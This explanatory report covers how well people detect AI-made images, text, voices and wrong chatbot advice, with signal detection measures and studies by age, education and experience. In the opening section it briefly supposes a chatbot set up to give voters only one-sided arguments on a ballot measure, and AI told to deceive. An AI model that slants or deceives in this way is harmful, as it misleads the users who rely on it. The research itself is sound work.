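# Unequal ability to detect AI errors, and the risk it poses to society

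## What does it mean to detect an AI error, and how is the ability measured?

An AI error is any false, fabricated or misleading output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, whether the system made a mistake or somebody told it to deceive. Examples include an AI-generated picture of an explosion that never happened and a wrong drug dose from a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. People differ in how often they notice such errors, and those who miss one may lose money or act on bad advice. A wider worry is that much of the checking of AI systems depends on ordinary users, workers and reviewers spotting faults and reporting them. Research on detection comes from psychology, computer science and political science, and the tests vary so much that two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same group of people without either being wrong.

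### Three tasks

Someone who sees a video of a politician confessing to a crime has to decide whether it is genuine. Judging a piece of content like this means deciding both whether an AI made it and whether what it conveys is true. These are separate questions, because an AI can write a true headline and a genuine photograph can have a false caption.

The situation is different when a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give and gets a confident wrong number. The tenant wanted help and has every reason to accept the answer. An eye for odd-looking skin or lip movements doesn't help here, because catching the mistake takes some knowledge of tenancy law or the habit of looking things up.

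Detecting an AI error can also mean noticing a slant. For example, a voter may ask a chatbot to explain a ballot measure and get only the arguments in favour, because whoever set up the chatbot wanted it that way. Every sentence may be accurate, so the voter has to notice that the answer is one-sided. Studies of AI persuasion usually report a persuasion effect, meaning the change in opinion that a conversation causes compared with a control group, often in points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a poor measure of detection, because a voter can see the slant and still find the arguments convincing, or miss it and remain unmoved. A proper test would mix one-sided conversations with balanced ones and ask after each whether the chatbot had taken a side. The balanced ones are needed because a person who suspects every chatbot would otherwise get a perfect score.

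### Telling skill from suspicion

Any test made up only of fakes has the same problem. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for studying the senses, avoids it by measuring two rates. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person flags as fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items that the person flags as fake.

The theory assumes that every item leaves the viewer with some impression of fakeness, stronger on average for fakes, though the two sets of impressions overlap. The viewer sets a threshold somewhere along that scale and answers "fake" to whatever exceeds it. Discernment is how far apart the two sets of impressions lie. Response bias is where the viewer puts the threshold. To estimate both, researchers convert each rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes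 about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell fakes from real items, and higher values mean better discernment. A negative c means the person leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means they lean towards "real".

Suppose Ana flags 80% of fakes and 40% of real items, while Ben flags 60% of fakes and 20% of real items. Ana looks like the better detector when measured by fakes caught, and Ben when measured by real items left unflagged. Their discernment is the same, because z(80%) − z(40%) is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09 for Ana, and z(60%) − z(20%) is 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09 for Ben. They differ in bias, with Ana leaning toward flagging items and Ben leaning equally far toward accepting them.

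| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 80% | 60% |
| Real items flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 (towards "fake") | +0.29 (towards "real") |
| Score when half the items are fake | 70% | 70% |
| Alarms that are right when half are fake | 67% | 75% |
| Alarms that are right when 1 in 100 is fake | 2% | 3% |

The sign of c depends on what a study treats as the signal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, use AI-made pictures as the signal, as in the formulas above. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023), in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, use true headlines. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* does the same, so a "false alarm" there means believing something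 false. Switching the signal reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged, so readers who overlook the switch could easily mistake a suspicious group for a gullible one.

Real data show why it is useful to measure d′ and c separately. Kim and colleagues recomputed both for 1,667 adults who had judged portraits online between August 2025 and February 2026, some photographs and some generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. Average d′ fell from 2.33 among people in their 20s to 0.87 among those in their 60s, while c stayed near zero at every age. The older participants were worse at telling the two kinds of portrait apart, but no more trusting or suspicious than the younger ones. An AI model tested on the same pictures in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, flagged every AI portrait but also 22.7% of the real photographs. Its d′ of 3.41 was far higher than that of people in their 20s, but its bias towards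 answering "AI" (c = −0.97) lowered its overall score to about 88.5%, the same as theirs.

The formulas work less well on short tests. A perfect hit rate has an infinite z-score, so researchers commonly add half an item to each count. With ten real and ten AI portraits per person, as in this study, that adjustment caps d′ at about 3.4, however good the person is.

Suspicion has drawbacks as a substitute for skill. According to research reviewed in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), warnings about manipulated video may make people more likely to reject authentic clips without helping them spot fakes. People caught on genuine recordings can also exploit this doubt by claiming the evidence is fabricated.

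### When fakes are rare

In most detection tests, half the items are fake. That proportion does not match daily life, and it affects how often a flagged item is actually fake. Suppose that Ana and Ben each see 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake. Ana flags 80 of the fakes and 3,960 of the 9,900 real items, so about 2% of the items she flags are fake. Ben flags 60 fakes and 1,980 real items, so about 3% of his are. Ana now judges 60% of all items correctly and Ben 80%, although their discernment is still the same. Ben scores higher only because he is more inclined to judge items real, as most of them are, but he misses 40 fakes while Ana misses 20. Which of them does better depends on how much harm a missed fake does.

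Even a skilled person can be wrong about most of the items they flag when fakes are rare. A person with a d′ of 2.33 and no bias, the average for people in their 20s in the portrait study, would catch about 88% of fakes and wrongly flag 12% of real items. If one item in a hundred were fake, only about 7% of the items that person flagged would be fake. In practice, people probably grow less suspicious when fakes are rare, which would raise that figure, but a test with equal numbers of real and fake items cannot show by how much.

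### Over-trust

For the tenant with the wrong answer, the natural measure is whether the tenant follows it. Over-trust, which most of the literature calls overreliance, is the share of wrong outputs that a person follows. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour rather than a feeling, since somebody can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer to save time. Researchers also need the share of right outputs followed, because a person who ignores all advice has no over-trust but misses the useful advice. The gap between the two rates shows whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

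In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced, using listings collected in June 2026 and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the plain verdict followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice, a gap of about 12 points. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. That group followed 77.4% of right advice and 64.6% of wrong advice, a gap of about 13 points. Over-trust was therefore 8 points higher in the second group, while the ability to pick out bad advice was nearly the same.

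Yet the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Because the advice was right three times in four, following it more often led to more correct answers. A participant who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, better than the average in any of the four groups. People who over-trust an AI can therefore score well on accuracy alone if the AI is usually right, and the harm shows up only in the cases where it is wrong.

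A plain follow rate can overstate the AI's influence because it includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. Some researchers therefore record people's answers before showing them the advice and count how often they switch. For numerical answers, they use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the AI's answer divided by the distance between that answer and the person's first one. Someone who guesses 200, hears 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that all of these measures are poorly suited to open conversation. A long chat has no single moment of decision, the user may accept one claim and reject the next, and questions about careers or relationships may have no correct answer to score against. One remedy they propose is to plant known errors in a conversation and watch whether users check them.

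### Calibration

Whether a person looks up an answer depends partly on how sure they feel, so it matters whether their confidence is well calibrated. A well-calibrated person who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. The simplest check subtracts accuracy from average confidence, so a positive result means overconfidence. But a person who reports 70% confidence on every item and gets 70% right would pass this check while having no idea which answers to double-check. A second measure, often called resolution, compares confidence on right answers with confidence on wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution by averaging the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, so being 90% sure carries a penalty of 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right.

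How researchers ask about confidence can decide the result. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) cites studies in which people judging deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of real people) were overconfident, and others that found a modest link between confidence and accuracy. In August 2022, Dobbs and colleagues had 500 Americans rate 140 news headlines and give their confidence after each one. The study measured how much of the available insight people had into their own errors. The average was 0.86, where 1 is ideal, with no significant difference by age, education or gender. Lyons and colleagues had earlier asked Americans how they compared with other people at recognising made-up news. Three in four overrated themselves, and the correlation between perceived and actual ability was about 0.1. People may doubt a particular answer and still believe that they are above average.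 The task Dobbs and colleagues used was also fairly easy, and miscalibration tends to grow with difficulty.

### Headline tests

Much of the evidence on false news comes from quizzes in which people sort headlines into real and fake. Researchers long wrote their own quizzes, with different mixtures of true and false items, so the results were hard to compare. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, set out to build a standard version. They generated thousands of false headlines with GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and took true headlines from news and polling organisations with strong records for accuracy. Expert panels cut a pool of 413 headlines to 100. After 409 Americans sorted those, the researchers used statistical analysis to pick the ten real and ten fake headlines that best distinguished stronger from weaker performers.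 One fake headline is "New Study: Clear Relationship Between Eye Color and Intelligence", and one real headline is "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms by 2021".

The test takes about two minutes and yields several scores. The total out of 20 measures discernment, with separate scores for the ten real and ten fake headlines. Distrust is the number of "fake" answers beyond ten, and naivety is the number of "real" answers beyond ten. A person who catches all ten fakes but accepts only four real headlines scores 14, the American median. A person who gets seven of each right also scores 14, but has a distrust score of 0, while the first person's is 6.

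A test that contains only fakes can make a lesson look successful when it has only made people more suspicious. In mid-2020, Maertens and colleagues tested 421 American players of *Bad News*, a browser game about manipulation techniques. After the game, players caught more fake headlines but also rejected more real ones, and their total score did not reliably change. A pooled re-analysis of the game's experiments, summarised in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found that in all but two cases players became more suspicious without getting better at telling real news from fake.

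The test mostly measures a sense of what is plausible. For example, nobody can tell from a headline's wording whether a hotel chain has really given up small bottles. The fake headlines are also more often about governments, vaccines and manipulation than the real ones are, so familiarity with this kind of fake headline helps a lot. Although an AI wrote the fakes, participants judge only whether each headline is true, not who wrote it.

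### What a gap between groups can mean

One group may outscore another because it is better at telling real from fake, or because the groups differ in bias or past exposure. In a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 11,561 participants, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* links higher education with a tendency to answer "true", which would lower a group's score on a quiz made up mostly of fakes and raise it on one made up mostly of real news. The same analysis found that people more often judged familiar headlines to be true, and people who have made AI pictures themselves may know what to look for. Harm also depends on exposure as well as skill, so someone who scores poorly but rarely sees fakes may be harmed less than someone who scores well but sees them daily.

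Testing conditions can also shift scores. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.6% when people were hurried, so a group that rushes will look less able. In the portrait study, four in five participants used a phone, and narrow screens showed smaller pictures. Age was still by far the strongest predictor of accuracy after Kim and colleagues adjusted for device and sex, which is evidence against phone use as the main explanation for the age difference. However, they had no control over lighting or viewing distance.

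Sampling is harder to rule out. The portrait study spread through online communities and social media, and its unpaid volunteers included 764 people in their 20s but only 79 in their 60s. People in their 60s who take such a test for fun are unlikely to be typical of their age, though it is hard to say which way this biases the result. The MIST's statistical performance depended more on which company supplied the participants than on whether they were American or British, even with samples matched to the national population. Maertens and colleagues advise against comparing countries' scores directly.

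Even a sound difference between group averages may be a poor guide to one person's ability. In the headline study by Dobbs and colleagues, people aged 63 and over had slightly better discernment than those aged 18 to 32, by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older participant would outscore a randomly chosen younger one about 58% of the time. The portrait study has one of the wider age gaps, with people in their 20s getting 88.5% correct and those in their 60s 65.9%, but by the same rough calculation the older person would still score higher in about one pair in eight. Individual scores are also noisy. Someone who would get 80% right in the long run will often score anywhere between 70% and 90% on a twenty-item test. MIST scores taken eight to nine months apart correlated at only 0.58, though a change of format between the two sittings probably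 lowered that figure.

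## Who is taken in by AI-generated images, voices, video and text?

On average, people are only slightly better than chance at telling AI-made content from genuine content. Some do far better than others, and age is the best documented difference between them.

### The average result

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Participants averaged 55.5% correct at detecting deepfakes, where guessing would give 50%. These findings are now dated, because the team last searched for papers in October 2024 and all the deepfakes came from older systems.

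| Kind of deepfake | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38–83% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 48–67% |
| Image | 18 | 53.2% | 42–65% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37–66% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 49–62% |

Diel and colleagues call these results chance level because every interval includes 50%. But the interval for audio is wide enough to fit either guessing or considerable skill. The review also gives a pooled odds ratio equivalent to a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, which is worse than guessing. This is compatible with the chance-level results if people tend to answer "real". In a test with equal numbers of fakes and genuine items, someone who catches 39% of the fakes and accepts 72% of the genuine items scores 55.5%.

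Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments that used only still pictures of faces. The 13,197 participants had an average accuracy of 56.1%. This is almost the same as the earlier figure, yet they conclude that people do beat chance. Accuracy was higher on real faces than on deepfakes, which again suggests a lean towards answering "real". Results varied a great deal between studies, partly with the year of publication and the type of deepfake, so the average is a poor guide to how well people will detect images from any one generator.

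Short texts give similar results. In a study by Georgetown University researchers (Europa Press, *Los usuarios apenas distinguen las publicaciones políticas creadas por IA*, 2026), published in *PNAS* on 23 November 2026, 1,122 people tried to tell real social media posts about the 2024 US presidential debate from AI-written ones. They picked out the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons (SMC España, *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA*, 2026). For a person without bias, that corresponds to a d′ (signal detection theory's measure of discernment) of less than 0.5. Participants did better on TikTok posts than on X posts, and tended to attribute posts with a negative tone to humans and those with a positive tone to AI.

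Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told SMC España that some of the supposedly human posts may have come from AI. The researchers had screened for automated accounts with Botometer, a tool he considers unreliable, and a human account holder can also use a chatbot to write. The objection is fair, but it probably changes the result little. If one "human" post in ten was really AI-written, and participants split evenly when both posts in a comparison came from AI, their accuracy on the remaining comparisons would be about 59.6% instead of 58.6%. If one in five was AI-written, it would be about 61%.

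A smaller experiment from the same month shows the bias towards answering "human" more directly. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67.3% of human-written posts but only 43.0% of posts that an AI had reworked. Excluding "don't know" answers, they labelled half of the AI-altered posts and a quarter of the human ones as AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a clear bias towards "human" (c of about +0.3). This bias lowered overall accuracy because about three quarters of the judgments concerned AI-altered posts. Participants were also about twice as likely to give a wrong "definitely" answer about an AI-altered post (10.6%) as about a human one (5.1%).

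Detection rates varied somewhat with the AI model and its instructions. Participants recognised 48.9% of the posts reworked by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 37.2% of those reworked by Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. Posts to which the AI had added an idea were easier to spot (48.6%) than posts it had only polished (38.7%). Telling the AI not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to spot, and participants recognised 44.6% of them.

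Groups can't differ much when nearly everyone scores close to chance. Differences between people show up better on material that at least some of them can judge well, such as AI portraits from 2025.

### The portrait experiment

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 between August 2025 and January 2026. The portrait scores in the previous section come from the same experiment. Kim and colleagues recomputed them from a public release of the data, which included three more participants.

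Kim and Kim started with 70 photographs from a public collection of portraits. In July 2025 they gave each one to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Imagen 3, asked each system to write a prompt that would recreate the picture, and ran that prompt on the same system. This produced 140 AI portraits that resembled the real ones in subject and composition, so participants could not tell them apart just by learning what sort of person AI tends to depict. A white patch in the corner of every picture covered any marks that could show which ones were AI-generated.

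Participants first judged four practice portraits and learned after each whether they had been right. They then judged 20 more, one at a time, with no feedback and no time limit. Ten of these were real, and five came from each of the two generators. No participant saw the same person twice.

The mean score was 85.2% and the median 90%, far above the averages in the two meta-analyses. This may partly be because a single clear portrait is easier to judge than a video or a compressed picture in a news feed. Volunteers who enjoy such quizzes may also be better at them than most people. Kim and Kim suggest that the public may be learning what AI pictures look like, but a single round of testing cannot show whether anyone has improved.

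The recomputed scores from Kim and colleagues show where the decline with age begins.

| Age | Participants | Mean accuracy | d′ | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 | 10.0 points |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 | 10.2 points |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 | 14.2 points |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 | 17.3 points |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 | 16.7 points |

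Accuracy hardly changes between the 20s and the 30s, then drops by 6 to 9 percentage points with each decade, while response bias stays near zero.

Scores also varied more within the older groups. Some of the variation in any group is luck. By a rough calculation, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points among people in their 20s and 11 points among those in their 60s. Without luck, the standard deviation would be about 7 points in the younger group and 13 in the older one, so people in their 60s seem to differ from one another nearly twice as much as people in their 20s do.

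### Phones, computers and image generators

Kim and Kim found that accuracy fell more steeply with age among the 1,330 people who used a phone than among the 334 who used a computer. It fell by 0.607 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.230 on computers. Between ages 25 and 65, that is a drop of about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer.

A small screen could hide the fine detail that reveals a portrait as AI-generated, and ageing eyes would make this worse. But participants chose their own device, and a 65-year-old who takes an online quiz on a computer may be more comfortable with technology than one who takes it on a phone. Few older people took the test on a computer. Researchers would have to assign devices at random to separate the effect of the screen from the effect of who uses it.

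Detection also depended on which model generated the portrait. Phone users detected 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits but 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o ones, and their detection of ChatGPT-4o portraits declined faster with age (0.756 points per year of age, against 0.479 for Imagen 3). The difference in decline was larger among computer users, whose detection fell by 0.632 points per year of age for ChatGPT-4o portraits but by only 0.097 for Imagen 3 portraits, which is hard to distinguish from no decline.

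The size of the age gap therefore depends on which system made the pictures. A somewhat more convincing generator seems to widen the gap, because older viewers' accuracy falls more than younger viewers'. A generator good enough to fool everybody would close it, since people of all ages would be guessing. The experiment tested only two generators, both as they stood in July 2025, so it cannot show whether newer ones widen the gap or close it. It also used only portraits, and the pattern may differ for news scenes or video.

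### Older women, confidence and exposure

Among phone users, men and women did about equally well overall, but women scored 7.7 points lower than men among people in their 50s and 16.0 points lower among those in their 60s. Women in their 50s were 12.7 points less accurate than women in their 40s, and women in their 60s were another 10.3 points less accurate. Kim and Kim found no such pattern among computer users, though that group included too few older people to rule it out. The gap between men and women in their 60s is also based on a small number of people.

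After the test, participants rated how confident they were in detecting AI images and how often they saw them. More confident people scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.41 among phone users), and so did people with more exposure (0.25). Whether people liked or disliked AI images made no difference. Kim and Kim estimated that older participants' lower confidence accounted for about a sixth of the decline in scores with age and their lower exposure for about a twentieth, leaving nearly four fifths unexplained.

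Confidence also fell more steeply with age among women than among men, and this accounted for part of the difference between them. But participants rated their confidence after judging 20 portraits, so struggling with the task may have lowered it. Some third factor, such as poor eyesight, may also have caused both the low scores and the low confidence. Finding out whether older women would do better if they trusted their own eyes more would require an experiment that changed people's confidence and then measured their accuracy.

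Participants also ticked the clues they had used, but a fault in the online form ticked nearly every box for 202 people. In the original analysis, which included those people, phone users who looked at the texture of skin or fabric scored 4.0 points higher than others of the same age and sex, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. When Kim and colleagues removed the 202 people, texture was the only visual clue still associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 points. More than a third of participants said they had examined the eyes, and they did worse than others.

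### Could older people ask an AI instead?

Someone who struggles to tell whether a portrait is AI-generated could ask a chatbot. Kim and colleagues gave 198 of the same pictures to 19 AI models. The best of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 did about as well as people in their 20s and 30s. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of five newer models tested in July, scored 92.8%, about 4 points above people in their 20s. Every model in the top half of the ranking beat the averages for people in their 50s and 60s.

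Accuracy varied widely between models, though, and the four weakest scored below the average for people in their 60s. Llama 4 Maverick recognised nearly all the real photographs but identified only 9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite error, answering "AI" for 87% of all pictures, and scored 64.0%. Each model saw four labelled examples before the test. When the researchers repeated the test with different examples, about one verdict in four changed at least once over six runs, but some of those changes came from the models' ordinary variation between runs.

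A good model would considerably improve a typical 65-year-old's accuracy in telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. But it only helps people who think to ask, and someone who sees nothing odd about a portrait has little reason to check it.

### Children and education

Kim and Kim tested only people aged 20 to 69, but *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (*Journal of Applied Gerontology*, 24 June 2026) compares older adults with children and reports that the two groups differ in how accurately they recognise AI images. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of ageing, because children and older adults also differ in eyesight, schooling and time spent with AI pictures.

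The portrait experiment has a milder version of this problem. Its participants in their 60s differ from those in their 20s in age and in the technology they grew up with. If unfamiliarity is the main cause of the decline, the gap should shrink as people who used AI tools when young grow older. If the cause is poorer eyesight or slower visual processing, today's young adults will eventually have the same difficulty. Following the same people over many years would help distinguish these explanations. Image generators would change in the meantime, so researchers would have to test participants on a fixed set of old pictures as well as new ones.

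There is much less evidence on education. Kim and Kim analysed age, sex and device but not schooling. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) is the nearest evidence. It uses 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people. Six language models, including GPT-4o and small models that anyone can download, had written some of the texts. Participants rated whether a human or a machine had written each text and, on a separate scale, whether it was legitimate or fake news. Their ratings of who had written the text were almost identical for human and machine texts. People who claimed more expertise in the field made more accurate judgments (a correlation of 0.35), while political orientation made no significant difference.

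This is weak evidence about education. Expertise in a field is different from years of schooling, and participants rated their own expertise. Each person judged only about two texts, too few to measure ability well. Expertise also predicted accuracy even though participants as a group could not tell the two kinds of text apart, which is odd. Perhaps less expert participants were wrong more often than right, which offset the experts' correct answers, or perhaps expertise helped mainly in judging whether the news was fake. Loth and colleagues also sorted participants into "Skeptics", who distrusted nearly everything, and "Believers", who trusted nearly everything, but these groups differ in response bias rather than discernment.

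Schooling may well help people less with spotting AI-generated portraits than with spotting false headlines. General knowledge can make a false headline look implausible, but little that people learn at school would help them recognise artificial skin in a portrait.

### Practice with AI-written text

Experience with AI tools can make people much better at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to judge whether 300 English non-fiction articles were written by humans or by 2024 language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and to explain each verdict (*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, January 2025). Five of the readers often used language models for their own writing, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. These five had no special training, and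 they did well even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI text or made it sound more human.

The figure is for a group, and groups make fewer mistakes than their members. If five readers err independently and each is right about 93% of the time, their majority verdict will be wrong about once in 300 articles. If they tend to misjudge the same articles, each must be somewhat more accurate than that for the group to do as well. Either way, these readers were far above the 52% that Diel and colleagues found for text. They also had whole articles to judge, which contain many more clues than a social media post.

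The readers' explanations suggest that they relied heavily on words that language models overuse, but also noticed formality and a lack of originality. People without this experience can miss even a distinctive style. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* reports a study in which a representative sample of Britons rated answers from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and answers GPT wrote in the name of the same panellists. GPT used a more varied vocabulary than the panellists and avoided phrases that signal uncertainty. Participants didn't notice, and rated its answers slightly more authentic than the real ones.

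These results don't prove that using a chatbot teaches people to recognise its writing. People who use language models heavily may already be attentive readers, and five people are too few to represent all frequent users. A fair test would give chatbots to randomly chosen people and, some months later, compare how well they and others recognise AI text. Still, the gap between these five and the average participant in other studies of text is larger than the gap between people in their 20s and 60s in the portrait experiment.

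Experience seems to matter less with portraits. When Kim and Kim considered all their measures together, age predicted phone users' accuracy more than five times as strongly as exposure to AI images did. But seeing AI images is hardly comparable to using a chatbot to write. Scrolling past AI pictures teaches people little, since nobody points out which ones were fake. People who ask a chatbot for a draft know it is AI-written and may read it closely enough to correct it.

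### Does skill with faces carry over to voices?

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked the same people to sort real from AI-generated faces and real from AI-generated voices. Participants did better than chance on both tasks, but those who were good with faces were not reliably better with voices. This suggests that a single test may not identify people who can check all kinds of material.

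The result counts against a general talent for detection, but it doesn't rule one out. Short tests measure individuals poorly, which makes correlations between abilities look weaker than they are. Suppose the true correlation between skill with faces and skill with voices is 0.4, and people's scores on either test would correlate at only 0.5 with their scores on a retake. The observed correlation between the two skills would then be about 0.2, which a study could easily miss. Ivory and colleagues also consider whether the design of the experiment produced the result.

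Participants were more confident when they judged faces correctly, but their confidence in judging voices did not predict their accuracy. A person who hears a suspicious voice on the phone therefore cannot rely on feeling certain when deciding whether to hang up and call back. The portrait results are also limited as evidence about telephone fraud, because an older person who does badly with AI faces may do no worse than others with AI voices.

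Most such experiments use the voices of strangers, whereas a fraudster may copy the voice of a relative. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (September 2025) points out that people remember the voices of partners and friends in much more detail. A clone that fools strangers might not fool someone who knows the voice. The paper's experiments used only unfamiliar voices, so they do not show how much this helps, particularly on a short call over a poor line from someone who sounds upset.

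## Who believes false news, and does the pattern hold when AI writes it?

Older people are worse than younger people at recognising AI-generated portraits, but at least as good at recognising false headlines. Yet they visit more unreliable news sites and, in the United States, have shared more false stories. It is less clear whether schooling affects how well people recognise false headlines, because two large studies had conflicting results.

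### Age and education in two large studies

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), Sultan, Tump and colleagues pooled the raw data from 31 American experiments run between 2006 and 2023. The 11,561 adults in these experiments made 256,337 judgments and got 67.9% of the headlines right on average. Because the researchers had each individual answer, they could estimate how each trait relates to discernment while holding the other traits constant.

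People who were 31 years older (two standard deviations) scored 0.38 higher on d′, a measure of how well someone tells true headlines from false ones (95% interval 0.29 to 0.47). For people of average ability, that is roughly 6 more correct answers in a hundred. Older participants were also more inclined to call any headline false. A two-standard-deviation increase in education went with a d′ only 0.07 higher (interval 0.00 to 0.13), or about one more correct answer in a hundred. The difference was much larger for analytical thinking (0.66), which was measured with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

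The other study used the MIST, the quiz of ten real and ten fake headlines. Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues put it on a public website and analysed the answers of 66,242 volunteers from 24 countries in *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (2025). The answers arrived between June 2023 and July 2024, according to Dolan (2025), in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*. The mean scores out of 20 appear in ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*

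| Generation | Mean score | Education | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 16.42 | High school or less | 16.35 |
| Millennials | 17.58 | Some university, no degree | 17.04 |
| Generation X | 17.86 | Bachelor's degree | 17.59 |
| Baby Boomers | 17.84 | Graduate or professional degree | 17.92 |

The gap between Generation Z and Generation X is equivalent to 7 percentage points, and the gap between the least and most educated groups is equivalent to 8. Most of the generational difference is between Generation Z, whose oldest members were about 27, and everyone else. Millennials trail Baby Boomers by only a quarter of a point.

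These volunteers were unusually good at the task. The University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test* reports that the Americans among them averaged 17.64, or 88% correct, while Americans in a 2023 poll by the survey company YouGov got about two thirds right. But people under 30 did worst in that poll too, so their low scores in the larger study probably don't just reflect who volunteered.

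A third set of data suggests that older people's advantage is small. *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news* (Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler, 2024) analysed three surveys from 2018 with 9,944 respondents, selected by YouGov to resemble the US population. On a four-point accuracy scale, over-60s rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than under-30s did. They also rated mainstream headlines 0.16 points lower, so they were no better or worse at telling the two apart.

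The researchers had adjusted for political knowledge and interest, which both rise with age. If older people judge headlines better because they know more, that adjustment would hide their advantage. But Sultan and colleagues may have overestimated the advantage, because older people who take part in online experiments probably have better digital skills than most people their age. Dobbs and colleagues cite comparisons of online and offline studies that suggest this makes little difference. The results are consistent with older people having a small advantage or none, and do not support the idea that they are worse at judging headlines.

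The MIST volunteers also rated their own ability to tell real news from fake on a five-point scale. Generation Z had the lowest scores, but their ratings correlated more strongly with their scores than older generations' ratings did. The correlation was slightly weaker among people with degrees than among people with a high school education or less. Many graduates scored close to the maximum of 20, and such a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation with confidence, so the difference doesn't show that graduates overrate themselves.

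### Why the studies disagree about education

Dolan reports that the patterns generally held among Americans alone, and also when the researchers left Americans out. This suggests that the mix of countries doesn't fully explain them. The mix could matter because, outside English-speaking countries, a test in English partly measures how well people learned English, which usually goes with schooling.

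Response bias doesn't explain much either. If most people who take the MIST are too suspicious, educated people's slight tendency to answer "true" would raise their scores even if they were no better at telling true news from false. But even for people who started with a strong tendency to answer "fake", a shift of the size Sultan and colleagues found would add only about one percentage point, compared with a gap of 8 points.

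The choice of headlines may matter more. Maertens and colleagues produced the fake headlines for the MIST by giving GPT-2 examples from several questionnaires, including ones on belief in conspiracy theories and receptiveness to impressive-sounding nonsense. Educated people may be quicker to recognise that style. The false headlines in the pooled experiments came mainly from fact-checking organisations, so real publishers had written them to be believed. Sultan and colleagues found similar discernment for political, COVID-19 and general health headlines, but those categories don't measure how conspiratorial a headline sounds.

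It is hard to tell whether relying on volunteers makes the education gap look too small or too large. Somebody who left school at 16 and seeks out a news quiz is probably more interested in news than most people with the same schooling, which would make the gap look too small. But the website also drew visitors through university channels, and graduates who arrived that way may be better informed than other graduates, which would make it look too large. Recruitment clearly has large effects on scores. In the pooled experiments, participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had a d′ 0.6 higher than those from the survey marketplace Lucid, which is more than the difference associated with a 31-year age gap.

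The studies' results probably differ because they held different things constant. Sultan and colleagues compared people with different schooling but the same score for analytical thinking. Kyrychenko and colleagues adjusted for traits such as generation, gender and politics, but did not measure analytical thinking. If educated people judge headlines better because they think more analytically, controlling for analytical thinking removes most of that advantage. For illustration, if education and analytical thinking correlated at 0.3, removing that control would raise the estimate for education from 0.07 to about 0.27, well above zero.

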